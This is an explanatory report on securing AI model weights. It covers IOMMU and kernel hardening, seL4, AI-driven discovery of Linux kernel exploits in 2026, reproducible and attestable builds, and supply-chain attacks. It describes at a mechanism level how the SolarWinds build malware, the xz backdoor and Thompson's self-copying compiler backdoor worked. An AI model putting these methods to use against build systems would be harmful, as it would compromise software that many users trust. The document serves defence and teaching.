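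The driver gives the GPU the address of the weights in main memory, and the GPU copies them itself, without the processor moving each piece. Network cards and fast disks also use this method, called direct memory access. SELinux checks requests from programs, so it does not check these transfers. Without some other control, a malicious or hijacked device could read all of main memory.

The other control is the IOMMU (input–output memory management unit), a piece of hardware between the devices and main memory. It works much like the hardware that keeps programs out of each other's memory:

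1. The kernel gives each device, or group of devices, a table of the memory it may use.
2. When the driver prepares a transfer, the kernel adds the relevant areas to the table and marks them as readable, writable or both.
3. The device asks for an address. The IOMMU looks it up in the table and translates it into a physical location.
4. If the table has no matching entry, or does not permit that kind of access, the IOMMU blocks the transfer.
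5. After the transfer, the kernel removes the entry.

If the IOMMU's table is correct, a hijacked network card can reach its own buffers but not the weights. The table allows access in blocks of memory, usually four kilobytes each, so the card can also reach unrelated data that shares a block with its buffers. The GPU must be able to read the weights. Once they are in its own memory, the IOMMU no longer protects them from programs on that GPU, and keeping those programs separate depends on the GPU and its driver.

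Some IOMMU configurations also slow data exchange between GPUs in the same server by sending traffic on a longer route instead of directly from one GPU to another. Operators may therefore relax the controls or let devices access main memory without address translation.

The IOMMU protects the kernel from devices, but the kernel writes the tables that set which memory each device can access. An attacker who has hijacked the kernel can add an entry that lets any device read any memory. IOMMUs can also have bugs. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026060229* (2026) includes one that a local administrator could use to compromise the system.

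### Making the kernel harder to take over

The administrator's easiest way into the kernel is to load a module of new code. An operator can require every module to be signed with a trusted key. Linux's lockdown mode, added in 2019, closes other routes, such as writing to physical memory through a special file or starting an unsigned kernel in place of the running one. Its stricter setting also blocks several ways of reading kernel memory.

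These measures make it much harder for a dishonest administrator to turn root access into kernel access, if the administrator does not hold the signing key and cannot change the boot settings. They do not stop an administrator from reading the model runner's memory with a debugging tool, so SELinux must block that. They also do not fix bugs, and a signed GPU driver can have a flaw that lets an attacker gain kernel rights without loading anything.

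Blocking access to unneeded kernel features can keep attackers from reaching bugs in them. Copy Fail depended on an interface to the kernel's encryption code that most applications never use, and a seccomp filter can block that interface. The IPv6 exploit needed to create a network namespace, which Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 allows ordinary users to do by default. An operator can turn that off, but Red Hat warns that this breaks some containers and application sandboxes, which use the same feature to isolate programs.

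Some kernel features have to stay enabled because the server's software needs them. GhostLock was in the code for futexes, which programs use to coordinate their threads, and an operator could not simply block futexes on a server that runs a lot of multithreaded software. The model runner also needs the GPU driver, and seccomp, like SELinux, cannot check the data sent with an `ioctl` command.

Separate virtual machines give a stronger boundary because each has its own kernel. If the front end and the model runner were in different virtual machines, an attacker who hijacked the front end's kernel would still have to get through the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, to reach the runner. The operator can assign the GPU to the runner's virtual machine so that its large driver runs there instead of on the host. The host can still read the memory of both virtual machines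 unless the hardware is designed to prevent it.

Attackers have found ways through this boundary too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in live systems at Vercel, a cloud company. Researchers took full control of the host only in a laboratory, but reading its memory may be enough to expose model weights. A second flaw that autumn, covered in The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026), let a virtual machine take over the host program running it, but only in particular configurations.

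### What seL4 proves

Anderson's third requirement was a monitor small enough to analyse completely. Linux has about 40 million lines of code. The seL4 microkernel has roughly 10,000, because it does little more than divide up memory and processor time, pass messages and control who may use what. File systems, network code and drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

In 2009, a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed a computer-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel always behaves as described in a mathematical specification. The proof rules out whole classes of bugs behind Linux exploits, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after releasing it. Later proofs showed that a program running on seL4 cannot change or read another program's data without permission and, for some processors, that the compiled kernel matches its C code.

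The proofs rest on assumptions, and they stop at certain points:

- The hardware has to work as specified. The original proof also took the start-up code and some short, low-level routines on trust.
- The operator has to set up the permissions correctly. seL4 will enforce a bad configuration faithfully.
- The proof about reading data does not cover covert channels based on timing.
- The proofs have mainly covered seL4 on a single processor core, while AI servers have dozens or hundreds. They also go less far for the x86 processors in most servers than for some other designs.
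- Devices with direct memory access must be trustworthy, or an IOMMU must confine them. Otherwise a device could overwrite the kernel's memory and make the proof irrelevant.

That last assumption matters for accelerators. On seL4, a GPU driver would run outside the kernel, so the proof does not cover the driver's correctness. Extending it to the driver would take a huge amount of work. The original project took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and a GPU driver is far larger, changes often and depends on firmware inside the GPU that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

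A more practical design would run Linux and the GPU driver in a virtual machine on top of seL4. If an attacker hijacked that Linux kernel, seL4 could keep them away from other parts of the machine, such as a program that limits outgoing data. But it could not protect the weights, because the hijacked kernel would be managing them.

### How AI changed the search for flaws in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with unusual hacking ability, and restricted it to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. Given 100 known memory flaws in Linux, the model chose 40 as the most promising and produced working root exploits for more than half of those with no human help.

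The model also found new flaws and combined them. Linux places its kernel at a random location in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory does not know where to write. In nearly a dozen cases the model chained two to four flaws, for instance using one to discover the location and another to change the data there. Carlini and colleagues concluded that defences that only make an attack tedious may become much weaker, because a model can work through those steps quickly. They still class the random location as a hard barrier, although the model got past it several times.

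*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them. On a scale combining about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch found the evidence on discovery harder to interpret. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious,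 which saves people time.

In April, Mythos Preview could not exploit any Linux kernel flaw over a network, even after several thousand scans. *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had exploited such a flaw to run commands as root on servers using multipath TCP, which spreads a connection over several network routes. An attacker with a flaw like this does not have to hijack the front end first, so the policy confining the front end never applies.

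In November OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had built working root exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, put the cost at about $1,280 each, or $1.2 million in all. Gaining root does not by itself defeat SELinux, so a strict policy would probably have stopped some of these exploits. Still, at that average price, the $10,000 budget that RAND assigns to a capable individual would pay for seven. The main obstacle for such a person would be getting access to a comparable model.

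Defenders can use the same tools. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that OpenAI's work produced fixes as well as exploits. Each fix removes a flaw from every server that installs it. Kernel developers have also deleted old drivers and an entire telephone-networking subsystem that contained dozens of flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can check code before releasing it, but think attackers could have the advantage for a while.

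For now, people are the bottleneck. Developer Willy Tarreau said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said most reports were now correct, and different people were often finding the same bug. If two researchers can find a flaw independently, an attacker may find it too. Linus Torvalds has therefore asked people to treat bugs found with AI as already public.

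Operators also have less time to install fixes. According to Kroah-Hartman's slides *LLMs and the kernel security process*, the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven in 2026, so attacks now tend to start a week before disclosure. The slides cite no source for these figures. Kroah-Hartman recommends always running the latest kernel, and expects clearing the backlog to take at least 18 months. Installing a new kernel on an AI server usually requires restarting the server, using a compatible GPU driver and reloading the weights. Even an operator who updated promptly could have been exposed in October, because Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux did not yet have fixes for the TCP flaw when The Hacker News reported it.

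## How does a reproducible build show that a program came from its source code?

Operators usually download a new kernel or inference program as a binary, a file of numeric instructions for the processor. A compiler produced the binary from source code that the developers wrote. Reviewers can search source code for bugs and hidden functions, but very few people can do the same with a binary, which may contain millions of instructions. Because the server runs the binary, rereading the source code will not reveal whether someone altered the program after the review.

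In 2020 attackers took over a build server at SolarWinds, a company that sells network-management software, and added their own code to its updates. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) reports that the source code was untouched, so investigators found the change only by examining the build machines. By then many companies and government agencies had received the updates.

SolarWinds had signed those updates. A digital signature shows who released a file, but not which source code it came from, and users often have no other way to find out. In *Unlocking Reproducibility*, Hassanshahi, Mai and colleagues (2025) examined 1,198 of the most widely used Java packages and found a public, automated release process for 16 per cent and a signed record of the build for two packages. For another 39 per cent, GitHub had deleted the details of the build.

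A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, build environment and instructions gets bit-for-bit identical output. Independent parties can therefore build the program from the reviewed source code and compare their result with the file on the server. If the two match, the file is what that source code produces in that environment.

The match has to be exact because a very small change can be enough for an attack. On the x86 processors in most servers, the short forms of the "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" instructions differ by a single bit. Changing that bit in a password check could let in anyone who types a wrong password.

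*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (Méndez Veiga and Hänggi, 2025) stresses that a mismatch does not prove an attack, as it may be harmless. Someone also still has to review the source code, because a match does not make bad code safe.

### What makes two builds differ?

Compiling the same source code twice often gives two different files, because build tools copy details of the machine and the time of the build into their output.

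| Cause | How it changes the output | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current time into the program or its archive | Give every build the same date |
| File paths | The compiler records the directory it worked in | Build in an agreed directory, or tell the compiler to replace that part of the path |
| File ordering | File systems list the same directory in different orders, and tools process files as listed | Sort the list first |
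| Locale | Language settings change alphabetical order and date formats | Use one locale for every build |
| Parallelism | Jobs that run at the same time finish in a different order each time | Combine their results in a fixed order, or run that step as a single job |
| Embedded randomness | A tool generates a random identifier, key or certificate | Calculate identifiers from the source code, and add keys after the build |
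| Uninitialised memory | A tool writes out memory that it never filled | Fix the tool so that it clears the memory first |

The standard remedy for timestamps is `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a setting that build tools can read. It holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and tools that support it write that date instead of the current time. Developers often set it to the date of the last change to the source code:

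```
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --pretty=%ct)
```

Everyone who builds that version then gets the same date. A tool that doesn't support the setting still inserts the current time, so developers have had to add support one tool at a time.

Other causes can be hard to find from outside a project. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to rebuild programs designed to run inside secure hardware. CCF, Microsoft's framework for confidential applications, compiled without trouble, but the result did not match the official release until the developers revealed that they had built it in a directory called `/_w/CCF`. The build output of another program, Mystikos, depended on the build machine's file system. Wilde and colleagues recovered its original build path but still could not match the release.

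Two more of the programs, secure-hardware versions of the Nginx web server and the MongoDB database, generate a new certificate during every build, so not even their own developers can reproduce them. Wilde and colleagues point out that the developers could have supplied the certificate after the running program had proved its identity.

Digital signatures inside a program cause a similar problem. Common signature methods need an unpredictable random number, and making it predictable can expose the private key. Developers can usually leave a signature out of the comparison if it is attached at the end. That is harder when they sign one component, such as a boot loader, and then build it into a larger file.

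Timestamps, the best-known cause of mismatches, account for only a minority of them. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) searched about 86,000 mismatched packages for four common causes. They found build dates in 14.8 per cent, random build identifiers in 2.2 per cent, copied environment settings in 2.2 per cent and details of the machine's operating system in 1.3 per cent. Together the four explained about a fifth of the mismatches.

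Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, examined 134 packages more closely and identified 185 causes. Timestamps accounted for 18, different versions of build tools or dependencies for 47, and files that the developers' automated release process had changed or generated for 66. In one case, the developers had used version 3.2.3 of a tool called Cython, but the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated different code.

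### Fixing the build environment

To avoid such differences, rebuilders need the same versions of the same tools. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, saves a `.buildinfo` file with each package. The file lists the software present during the build, so a rebuilder can install the same versions. Ordinary documentation is often less reliable. Wilde and colleagues followed the instructions for Gramine, a tool for running programs in secure hardware, and built it on Ubuntu 22.04. Their build did not match the official release, which the developers had made on Debian 11 with particular dependencies and compiler settings.

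Nix and Guix are package managers designed to make the build environment part of the package's definition. They are called functional package managers because they treat a build like a mathematical function, whose output should depend only on its declared inputs. Nix works as follows:

1. A developer writes a recipe that lists the source code, with its checksum, and every tool and library the build needs.
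2. Nix turns the recipe into a derivation, an exact plan for the build.
3. It calculates a hash from all the inputs and uses it in the name of the output directory. If the developer changes the compiler version, the output goes into a different directory.
4. It runs the build in a sandbox, where the build cannot use any software that the recipe does not list.

Nix's standard recipes also set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` and check that the build path does not appear in the output. *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024) describes the main promise of this design as reliably repeating the same build on another machine or years later.

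Nix does not guarantee identical files. The hash in the directory name identifies the inputs, so two machines can put different files under the same name. The sandbox hides the machine's name but not its kernel version, and Nix gives each build the number of processor cores it may use. *Nix* (2026) argues that "repeatable" would be a better description than "reproducible", because Nix reliably produces a working program but not always the same bits.

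Such tools still seem to help. Wilde and colleagues examined commercial projects and found that three of the seven that used Nix or similar tools (Bazel and Yocto) were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that did not specify a build system. The numbers are small, and developers who choose these tools probably already care more about reproducibility.

### Three parties rebuild an inference server

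Suppose an AI company is about to install a new version of its inference server on the machines that hold its weights. It gives the source code and build recipe to three parties: its own security team, an outside auditor and a university laboratory. Each of them does the following:

1. Fetch the exact version of the source code that the reviewers approved, and check its checksum.
2. Recreate the build environment from the recipe.
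3. Compile the program.
4. Calculate the SHA-256 checksum of the result, sign it and publish it.

SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different checksum, and nobody has publicly shown a way to make two different files with the same one. The results might look like this, with the checksums shortened:

| Who built the file | Honest release | Company's build server hijacked |
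|---|---|---|
| Company's build server | `7c1e…a93f` | `e208…51bd` |
| Security team | `7c1e…a93f` | `7c1e…a93f` |
| Auditor | `7c1e…a93f` | `7c1e…a93f` |
| University laboratory | `7c1e…a93f` | `7c1e…a93f` |

In the second case, the installer should reject the file from the company's build server. An attacker who wants it to accept a malicious file must also make all three rebuilders report that file's checksum. If attackers have corrupted each rebuilder with probability 0.05, and each case is independent of the others, the probability that they have corrupted all three is

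0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000. With a single rebuilder it would be one in 20. The 5 per cent is only an assumption for the example, but the calculation shows how quickly the risk falls as independent rebuilders are added.

The company also has to decide how many rebuilders must agree. If the installer accepted a file that matched two of the three, attackers would need to control only two. The probability that they control at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about one in 138. Requiring all three to agree is safer against a malicious file, but it lets any one of them block a release. The probability that attackers control at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and they could then delay a security fix.

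All of these figures hold only if the three parties' builds are independent, which is difficult to achieve. To get identical files, the parties need the same compiler, and they will probably download it from the same place. If an attacker has altered that compiler or the package mirror that supplies it, all three may produce the same malicious program. Their checksums will match each other and that of the company's file, so the installer will accept the program.

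Suppose the probability of such a shared corruption is *s*, and the probability of corrupting each rebuilder separately is *p*. The probability that all three are corrupt is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*³.

With *s* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.05, this comes to about 0.0101, roughly 80 times the earlier figure. Adding rebuilders barely helps, because the shared compiler can corrupt all their builds at once. With ten rebuilders, the probability is still about 0.01.

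Rebuilders normally rely on shared sources. In their study of Nix packages, Malka and colleagues always fetched the build environment from the Nix project's official cache, which let them test packages separately and in parallel. This was reasonable for measuring whether builds give the same output, but a rebuilder who works this way would not notice if someone had tampered with the cache.

Rebuilders can reduce the overlap by using different mirrors, operating systems and hardware, and by compiling their tools and libraries from source. They still need an initial compiler, and an attack hidden in it can survive. Hugenroth and colleagues add that users cannot easily check what the rebuilders have in common, such as processors with the same backdoored firmware.

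### How often does rebuilding work?

Results vary widely between software collections. In 2024, Malka and colleagues rebuilt old packages from Nixpkgs, the main collection of Nix packages, and compared them with the files that the Nix project had originally produced. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported the results of Debian's own rebuilding service. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tested apps from F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android software, choosing only versions that F-Droid had already reproduced. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026) ran two automatic rebuilding tools on popular Python packages.

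| Collection | Sample | Rebuilt successfully | Bit-for-bit identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixpkgs | 709,816 package builds from 17 snapshots, 2017–2023 | Over 99% | 69–91%, depending on the snapshot |
| Debian | Packages for the next release, May 2026 | Not given separately | Over 98% |
| F-Droid | 18,904 app versions, 2018–2026 | 83.7% | 94% of successful rebuilds |
| Python packages | 10,449 releases without compiled parts | 68.0% and 56.5% | 15.4% and 19.1% of successful rebuilds |

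High rates of reproducibility took years to achieve. Hugenroth and colleagues note that Debian needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image, and that the share of its packages that were not reproducible fell from 6.1 per cent in the 2017 release to 2.0 per cent in the 2023 release. In Nixpkgs, the share of packages that rebuilt identically rose to just over 90 per cent by April 2023.

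Reproducibility can also fall suddenly. The range for Nixpkgs leaves out the snapshot from June 2020, when an update to pip, Python's package installer, changed how pip compiled files. Only 6 per cent of the Python packages in that snapshot were reproducible. Developers later fixed the problem, and the figure reached 98 per cent in April 2023.

The F-Droid results show that a program can stop being reproducible. Every version in the sample had been reproduced at least once, but only about 79 per cent could still be rebuilt with identical output. In 76 per cent of the failed rebuilds, a dependency was no longer available. In another 10 per cent, the source code itself had disappeared. An AI company that might need to investigate an old release should therefore archive all the source code and dependencies when it makes the release.

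Python packages did very well on reproducibility in Nixpkgs and very badly in the study by Dietrich and colleagues. The main reason is probably how the packages are built. The Nix project builds packages on its own servers from recorded recipes. Developers who publish on PyPI, Python's main package registry, can build a package on any machine and upload the result, and the registry does not keep a full record of how it was built.

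Rebuilders then have to guess, sometimes even about which source code to use. One of the two tools tried to rebuild version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun, but it chose source code from just before the developers updated the version number, so it produced version 1.5.1. Signed records of the build help only a little. When Solarin and colleagues compared rebuilds of the same packages with and without those records, the records raised the share they could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points.

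Many of the Python mismatches were harmless, such as a line naming the version of the packaging tool. A security team that investigated every mismatch would have to examine more than four-fifths of the rebuilt packages, and its staff would soon start ignoring the warnings. Dietrich and colleagues therefore wrote a program that disregards differences they consider harmless. Among packages whose source code they had matched, it accepted 60.2 per cent of one tool's rebuilds and 78.9 per cent of the other's. Users have to trust the rules for what counts as harmless, which people have checked by hand but not proved correct by computer.

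Solarin and colleagues also allowed some harmless differences when they tested 34,005 packages from four registries, including PyPI. Among packages without signed build records, 53 to 87 per cent of completed rebuilds passed, depending on the registry.

Reproducibility rates for inference servers are probably lower than most of these figures. These servers rely heavily on compiled GPU code, and Dietrich and colleagues excluded packages with compiled parts because such packages are harder to reproduce. Solarin and colleagues included them and found that they passed far less often. NVIDIA also distributes some important GPU libraries only as binaries, so outsiders can check that they have the file NVIDIA released but cannot rebuild it.

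Operators often package an inference server and everything it needs as a container image. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) tested Dockerfiles, the instructions for building such images, from public projects. Of those that built successfully, only 2.7 per cent produced identical images without changes. For 78.7 per cent, the contents still differed after the experimenters changed the build settings to remove common causes of variation and ignored details such as file dates.

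The results were also poor for software designed for secure hardware, where users have the most reason to check. Wilde and colleagues could reproduce only 10 of 115 deployments, and they needed the developers' help for three of those. Of the 115, 88 lacked published source code, a published reference to compare a rebuild with, or both. The hardware can report the checksum of the program it is running, but without a reproducible build, a user cannot connect that checksum to any source code.

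### Who rebuilds, and who acts on a mismatch?

Méndez Veiga and Hänggi argue that reproducible builds benefit users only when independent parties rebuild the software and package managers or app stores respond to the results, by warning users or blocking the file. They found very few independent rebuilders in 2025. Malka and colleagues list what a working system would need: signed checksums from each rebuilder, stores of precompiled files so that users don't have to compile everything themselves, and package managers that check those files against the checksums that rebuilders agree on. They write that, with few exceptions, this infrastructure does not exist.

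When developers mark an app as reproducible, F-Droid builds the app itself, compares the result with the developers' own file and refuses to publish the app if they differ. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both builds. F-Droid also runs a server that rebuilds apps after publication. Nanni and colleagues point out that this server would add much more protection if someone other than F-Droid ran it, but nobody has yet done so.

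According to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), the project's software began in May 2026 to block new packages that cannot be reproduced from entering "testing", the collection that will become the next stable release. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package no longer reproducible. Debian runs this check itself before release, but does not require a user's computer to check a file against outside rebuilders' results before installing it.

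Lila (Malka and Engelen, 2026) collects results from independent rebuilders of Nix packages. After each build, a participant's computer calculates one checksum for the recipe and another for the output, signs them and sends them to a central database. Anyone can then look up whether different participants got the same output from the same recipe. A trial version has collected more than 150,000 reports. The central server is a weak point because it could withhold reports, although it cannot forge a participant's signature. Malka and Engelen hope that others will build tools on Lila that check these reports for ordinary users.

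Developers' priorities are another obstacle. Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked on programs for Intel's secure hardware, and 10 said their projects neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility. Yet five of the 12 called it essential for security, and one participant described it as an assumption rather than a feature.

An AI company that keeps its inference code secret can ask separate teams or auditors under contract, rather than the public, to rebuild the program. It can then set its servers to reject any file whose checksum those teams or auditors have not confirmed. This would protect the company's weights from a hijacked build server. Customers worried about their prompts could not repeat the build themselves, so they would have to trust the auditors.

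### Letting secure hardware vouch for a single build

Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds for software that is too difficult or too secret for others to rebuild. Instead of comparing several builds, the developer runs one build inside a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware signs a statement of what happened:

1. The virtual machine starts from an open-source system image, and the hardware records that image's checksum.
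2. The system downloads the source code and build instructions and records their checksum before running any of them.
3. It runs the build in a sandbox inside the virtual machine.
4. The hardware signs a certificate that links the system image, the source code and the finished program.
5. The developer publishes the certificate with the program and enters it in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
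6. A user checks the hardware maker's signature, the checksums and the log entry.

The sandbox is necessary because build instructions are programs, and malicious ones could otherwise alter the system that records the checksums. The hardware protects the virtual machine from the cloud company's software but does not separate programs inside the virtual machine from each other.

The build's output does not have to be the same every time, so developers can keep timestamps, random identifiers and embedded signatures. Hugenroth and colleagues built Clang, a large and widely used compiler, without changing its source code or build scripts. They also built packages that Debian's developers had found difficult to make reproducible. Starting the secure environment added 42 seconds and builds took about 14 per cent longer, so a 30-minute build would take about 35 minutes. With a stronger sandbox,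 builds took up to 68 per cent longer, and the same build would take up to about 51 minutes.

This would take much less work than making a complicated inference server reproducible. It also works when the source code is secret, because an auditor can review one version in private and publish its checksum, and customers can check that the certificate contains the same checksum. Hugenroth and colleagues believe that attestable builds would have prevented the SolarWinds attack or made it much harder.

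In exchange, users of attestable builds have to trust the hardware maker, whereas users of reproducible builds need at least one honest rebuilder with a clean machine. An attacker who steals the hardware's signing key, or finds a way to make the hardware sign false statements, can produce a valid certificate for a malicious program, and there may be no second build to compare it with. Hugenroth and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program for proving that security protocols work, but the proofs hold only if the hardware is trustworthy. Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro system, so its users would rely on Amazon for both the cloud service and the hardware that checks it.

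Developers can spread that trust by running a reproducible build on secure hardware from several makers and comparing the results. Users are protected as long as any one of the makers is trustworthy, and they don't need to know which. This works only if the program is reproducible, so developers would still have to do the work that attestable builds were meant to avoid. A company could instead combine the two methods, using reproducible builds for the parts of its inference server that allow it and attestable builds for the rest, such as compiled GPU code.

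## What malicious code can a reproducible build miss?

A reproducible build can expose code that attackers add during compilation, as in the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, but not code that was already in the files the rebuilders started from, as in the 2024 attack on xz.

### SolarWinds and xz

The SolarWinds attackers installed malware on the company's build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that worked on the investigation, describes how the malware operated:

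1. Every second, it looked for Microsoft's build tool among the running programs.
2. When it found the tool, it read the tool's memory to see whether SolarWinds was building Orion, its network-management product.
3. If so, it checked that one source file was the version the attackers expected, saved a copy and put their own version in its place.
4. When the build ended, it restored the original file.

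The check in step 3 prevented build errors that might have made developers suspicious. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the attackers first got harmless test code into an update in October 2019. They added the real backdoor in early 2020.

Compiling the reviewed source code on a clean machine would have produced a different file, which would have exposed the attack if Orion's build was otherwise reproducible. A second build on the same server would have matched the first, because the malware would have altered both.

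In the xz attack, the attacker was one of the people who published the software. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz, a widely used compression program, in 2021. Other accounts, probably run by the same attacker, complained that the volunteer in charge was too slow, and by December 2022 Jia Tan could approve changes alone. Nearly all of Jia Tan's work was ordinary, and *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight commits (recorded code changes) with malicious content.

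The backdoor's harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files for xz. The script that unpacked it during a build was only in the release archive, a bundle of source code that Jia Tan prepared and uploaded separately. On Debian and some other systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads xz's library. The backdoor replaced one of that program's functions, so anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands as root.

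Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, noticed that failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and traced the delay to xz. He reported the backdoor in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) before most Linux distributions had put the compromised version in a stable release.

Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that reproducible builds would not have helped anyone who started from that archive. Everyone who rebuilt from it in the same environment would have produced the same backdoored library, with matching checksums.

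### Comparing the archive with the repository

A file-by-file comparison of the archive and the repository would have shown the altered script. But legitimate archives often differ from their repositories too, because developers add manuals and ready-made configuration scripts. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) therefore proposes building the program from both the archive and the repository and comparing the results. This would detect a backdoor that changes the compiled library without flagging an extra manual.

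Malka tried this on the malicious version of xz, using the Linux distribution NixOS. At first, the libraries built from the archive and the repository were identical. The attacker's script added the backdoor only when it detected a build of a Debian or Red Hat-style package, and NixOS uses neither. After Malka set the variable that the script looked for, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. The check therefore has to run in an environment that the attacker is targeting.

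Distributions could also stop using hand-made archives. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that internet-facing servers depend on and found that only 10 used an archive generated automatically from the repository. Switching is not always possible: NixOS, for example, has to start from xz's ready-made archive because it needs xz to build the tools that prepare xz's repository code for compilation. Another option is to make the archive itself reproducible, as the developers of the PostgreSQL database have done.

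All of these checks require a known repository. In the four package registries that Solarin and colleagues studied, 14.7 to 42.4 per cent of packages had no valid repository address.

Reviewers who read the right repository may still miss some of the source code that gets compiled, because some build tools generate code during the build. Dietrich (2026), in *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds*, examined 28 popular Java packages for which Google's or Oracle's rebuild had used different source code from the developers' own build. Generated code was the main cause of the differences. Reviewers therefore need to check the tools that generate code as well as the repository.

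If Jia Tan had put the script in the repository too, the archive, the repository and every rebuild would have matched. Someone would then have had to find the backdoor by reading the code or watching what the program did.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) automates the second approach with a tool called Lily. Lily runs each new version of a program for ten minutes on automatically generated inputs and records which types of system call each input causes. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce. On average, Lily detected 90 per cent of backdoored commits and 83 per cent of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2 per cent of safe commits and 4.3 per cent of safe releases. The test set had only 13 backdoored commits and 50 backdoored releases.

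Kokkonis and colleagues believe Lily would have stopped three earlier real attacks, but they do not include xz among them. Jia Tan had got Google's automated testing service to switch off a feature that the backdoor later used. Lily would probably also miss a backdoor that sent out weights disguised as a model's answers, since sending real answers uses the same types of system call.

### Thompson's compiler attack

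Malicious code can also come from the compiler, even when the program's source code is clean. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in a 1984 lecture. The compiler for the C programming language is itself written in C, so people compile each new version with an older one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, took advantage of this in four steps:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password known to the attacker.
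2. Add a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both pieces into the output.
3. Compile this altered source code with the normal compiler, and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both pieces from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But when someone compiles the compiler source, the installed compiler recognises it and inserts both pieces of malicious code into the new compiler. The new compiler then adds the backdoor to the login program and both pieces to the next compiler. The malicious code can copy itself this way because a program can be written to print a complete copy of itself, along with any extra code it carries.

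Source code review cannot find this attack, and neither can rebuilders who all use the corrupted compiler. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that Thompson tried the attack, using a compiler that was never released to the public. A bug made the compiler one byte longer each time someone recompiled it, and its users noticed the growth.

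Criminals have used a simpler version that does not copy itself into new compilers. In 2015 they persuaded developers to download a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool. By one estimate, it added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone apps. Rebuilding an affected app with a genuine copy of Xcode could have exposed the attack.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develops a test for corrupted compilers from an idea by the programmer Henry Spencer. It needs a second compiler, *T*, from a different origin. Suppose the suspect compiler is *A*, and its developers say they made it by compiling the source code *s* with an earlier copy of the same compiler. The tester does the following:

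1. Compile *s* with *T*. Call the result *X*.
2. Compile *s* with *X*. Call the result *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit for bit.

*X* and *A* will contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, both do what *s* specifies, so they should give identical output when they compile the same code. Compiling *s* with *A* gives *A*, so compiling *s* with *X* should also give *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden code and *T* does not insert it, *Y* will not contain that code and will differ from *A*. If a different compiler originally produced *A*, the tester uses that compiler's source code in step 1.

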